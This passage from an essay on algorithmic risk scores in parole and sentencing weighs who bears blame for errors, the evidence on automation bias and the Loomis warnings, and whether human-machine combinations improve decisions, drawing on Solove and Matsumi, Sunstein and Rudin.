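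When a risk score is advisory, the commissioner is most clearly responsible for a decision that goes against the score, and she also has the most to lose from it. A commissioner who refuses parole to a man with a high score can cite the score if anyone complains. If she releases him and he commits a crime, she looks reckless for having ignored it. Albright's finding that judges in Kentucky became more lenient when the legislature's recommendation protected them from blame fits this pattern.

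In Rodríguez's case, several parties could also blame one another for the error. Someone had recorded the wrong answer, the company kept the weights secret, and the commissioners could say they had only considered a score that others had prepared. A board could prevent this by naming one official who must rule on a disputed answer before the hearing.

Decisive use makes lawmakers more responsible for errors. They have to state a cut-off, and auditors can count how many people it excludes and how many of them are arrested after they eventually leave prison. The old federal grid was public, and outsiders could challenge it. But a decisive score can also be secret. Louisiana's statute states the required risk level, but prisoners there may not know the points that make up their scores. Outsiders can audit the rule only if the state publishes the inputs and weights as well as the cut-off.

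Publication does not help someone whose score is correct but whose case is unusual. A commissioner who refuses to release a prisoner who is nearly blind and in a wheelchair has at least seen him, but lawmakers can defend a cut-off that keeps him in prison because it works well on average, even though they have never considered a case like his.

### Whether people and machines decide better together

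Many courts and scholars hope to avoid these difficulties by combining an algorithm's consistency with a person's judgment. Solove and Matsumi, in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (2024), call this the "Better Together Argument" and think it far too optimistic. They argue that people and algorithms decide so differently that combining them can make decisions worse, though they do not claim that people decide well alone.

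An algorithm can use only what someone has recorded as data, so it draws attention to whatever is easy to count. It is easier to count Rodríguez's earlier arrests than to measure how much he had changed since he was 16. A board also cannot learn from a prediction how much the risk of reoffending should matter compared with mercy or the gravity of the crime. Solove and Matsumi worry that a precise number will distract officials from that question. They also cite the scholar Ben Green's observation that governments adopt algorithms to make officials follow rules consistently, then ask the same officials to use discretion in overseeing the algorithms, usually without saying how to reconcile the two.

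In some studies, people deferred to automated systems, overlooked errors and departed from good advice in ways that made the results less accurate. Warnings may not solve this. In an experiment by Engel and Grgić-Hlača, the warnings that *Loomis* requires had no significant effect on participants' decisions. This casts doubt on the Wisconsin court's remedy, but it does not prove that the participants trusted the score too much. If they had given it little weight to begin with, the warnings would have had little to change.

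In defence of algorithms, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that they remove unwanted variation between decision-makers and can avoid the mental shortcuts that mislead people. Corbett-Davies, Goel and González-Bailón accept that badly designed algorithms can worsen old injustices, but argue that good ones can reduce the problems of unaided judgment. Rudin and colleagues strongly criticize secret scores but still want judges to start from a statistical estimate. They think that judges without data are more biased, less consistent, and decide in ways that nobody can inspect or adjust.

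Field evidence also weakens the claim that officials generally surrender their judgment to risk scores. The review by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found small effects on bail and sentencing, along with frequent overrides. These findings give little support to the hope that people and machines do better together, since small effects may mean that officials gain little from the scores. An official who usually ignores a score may still rely on it when it offers protection from blame.

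Solove and Matsumi see some value in human inconsistency, because a bias that affects only some decisions does less harm than one that affects them all. Suppose one commissioner in five unfairly distrusts men who entered prison as teenagers, and each such man appears before one commissioner. Of 100 such men who deserve release, 20 would stay in prison, while a gate with the same bias would hold all 100. But the 20 would struggle to prove the commissioner's bias, whereas an auditor with access to the gate's formula could find the fault and correct it for everyone. If the formula were secret, the prisoners would suffer the larger harm without that chance of a remedy.

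Rudin and colleagues suggest restricting how people may adjust a score, for instance by letting them lower the estimated risk but never raise it. Commissioners could then have discounted Rodríguez's disputed answer or given him credit for his rehabilitation. But they could not have raised his estimated risk, whether they disliked his manner in the interview or knew of a credible threat that the data left out.
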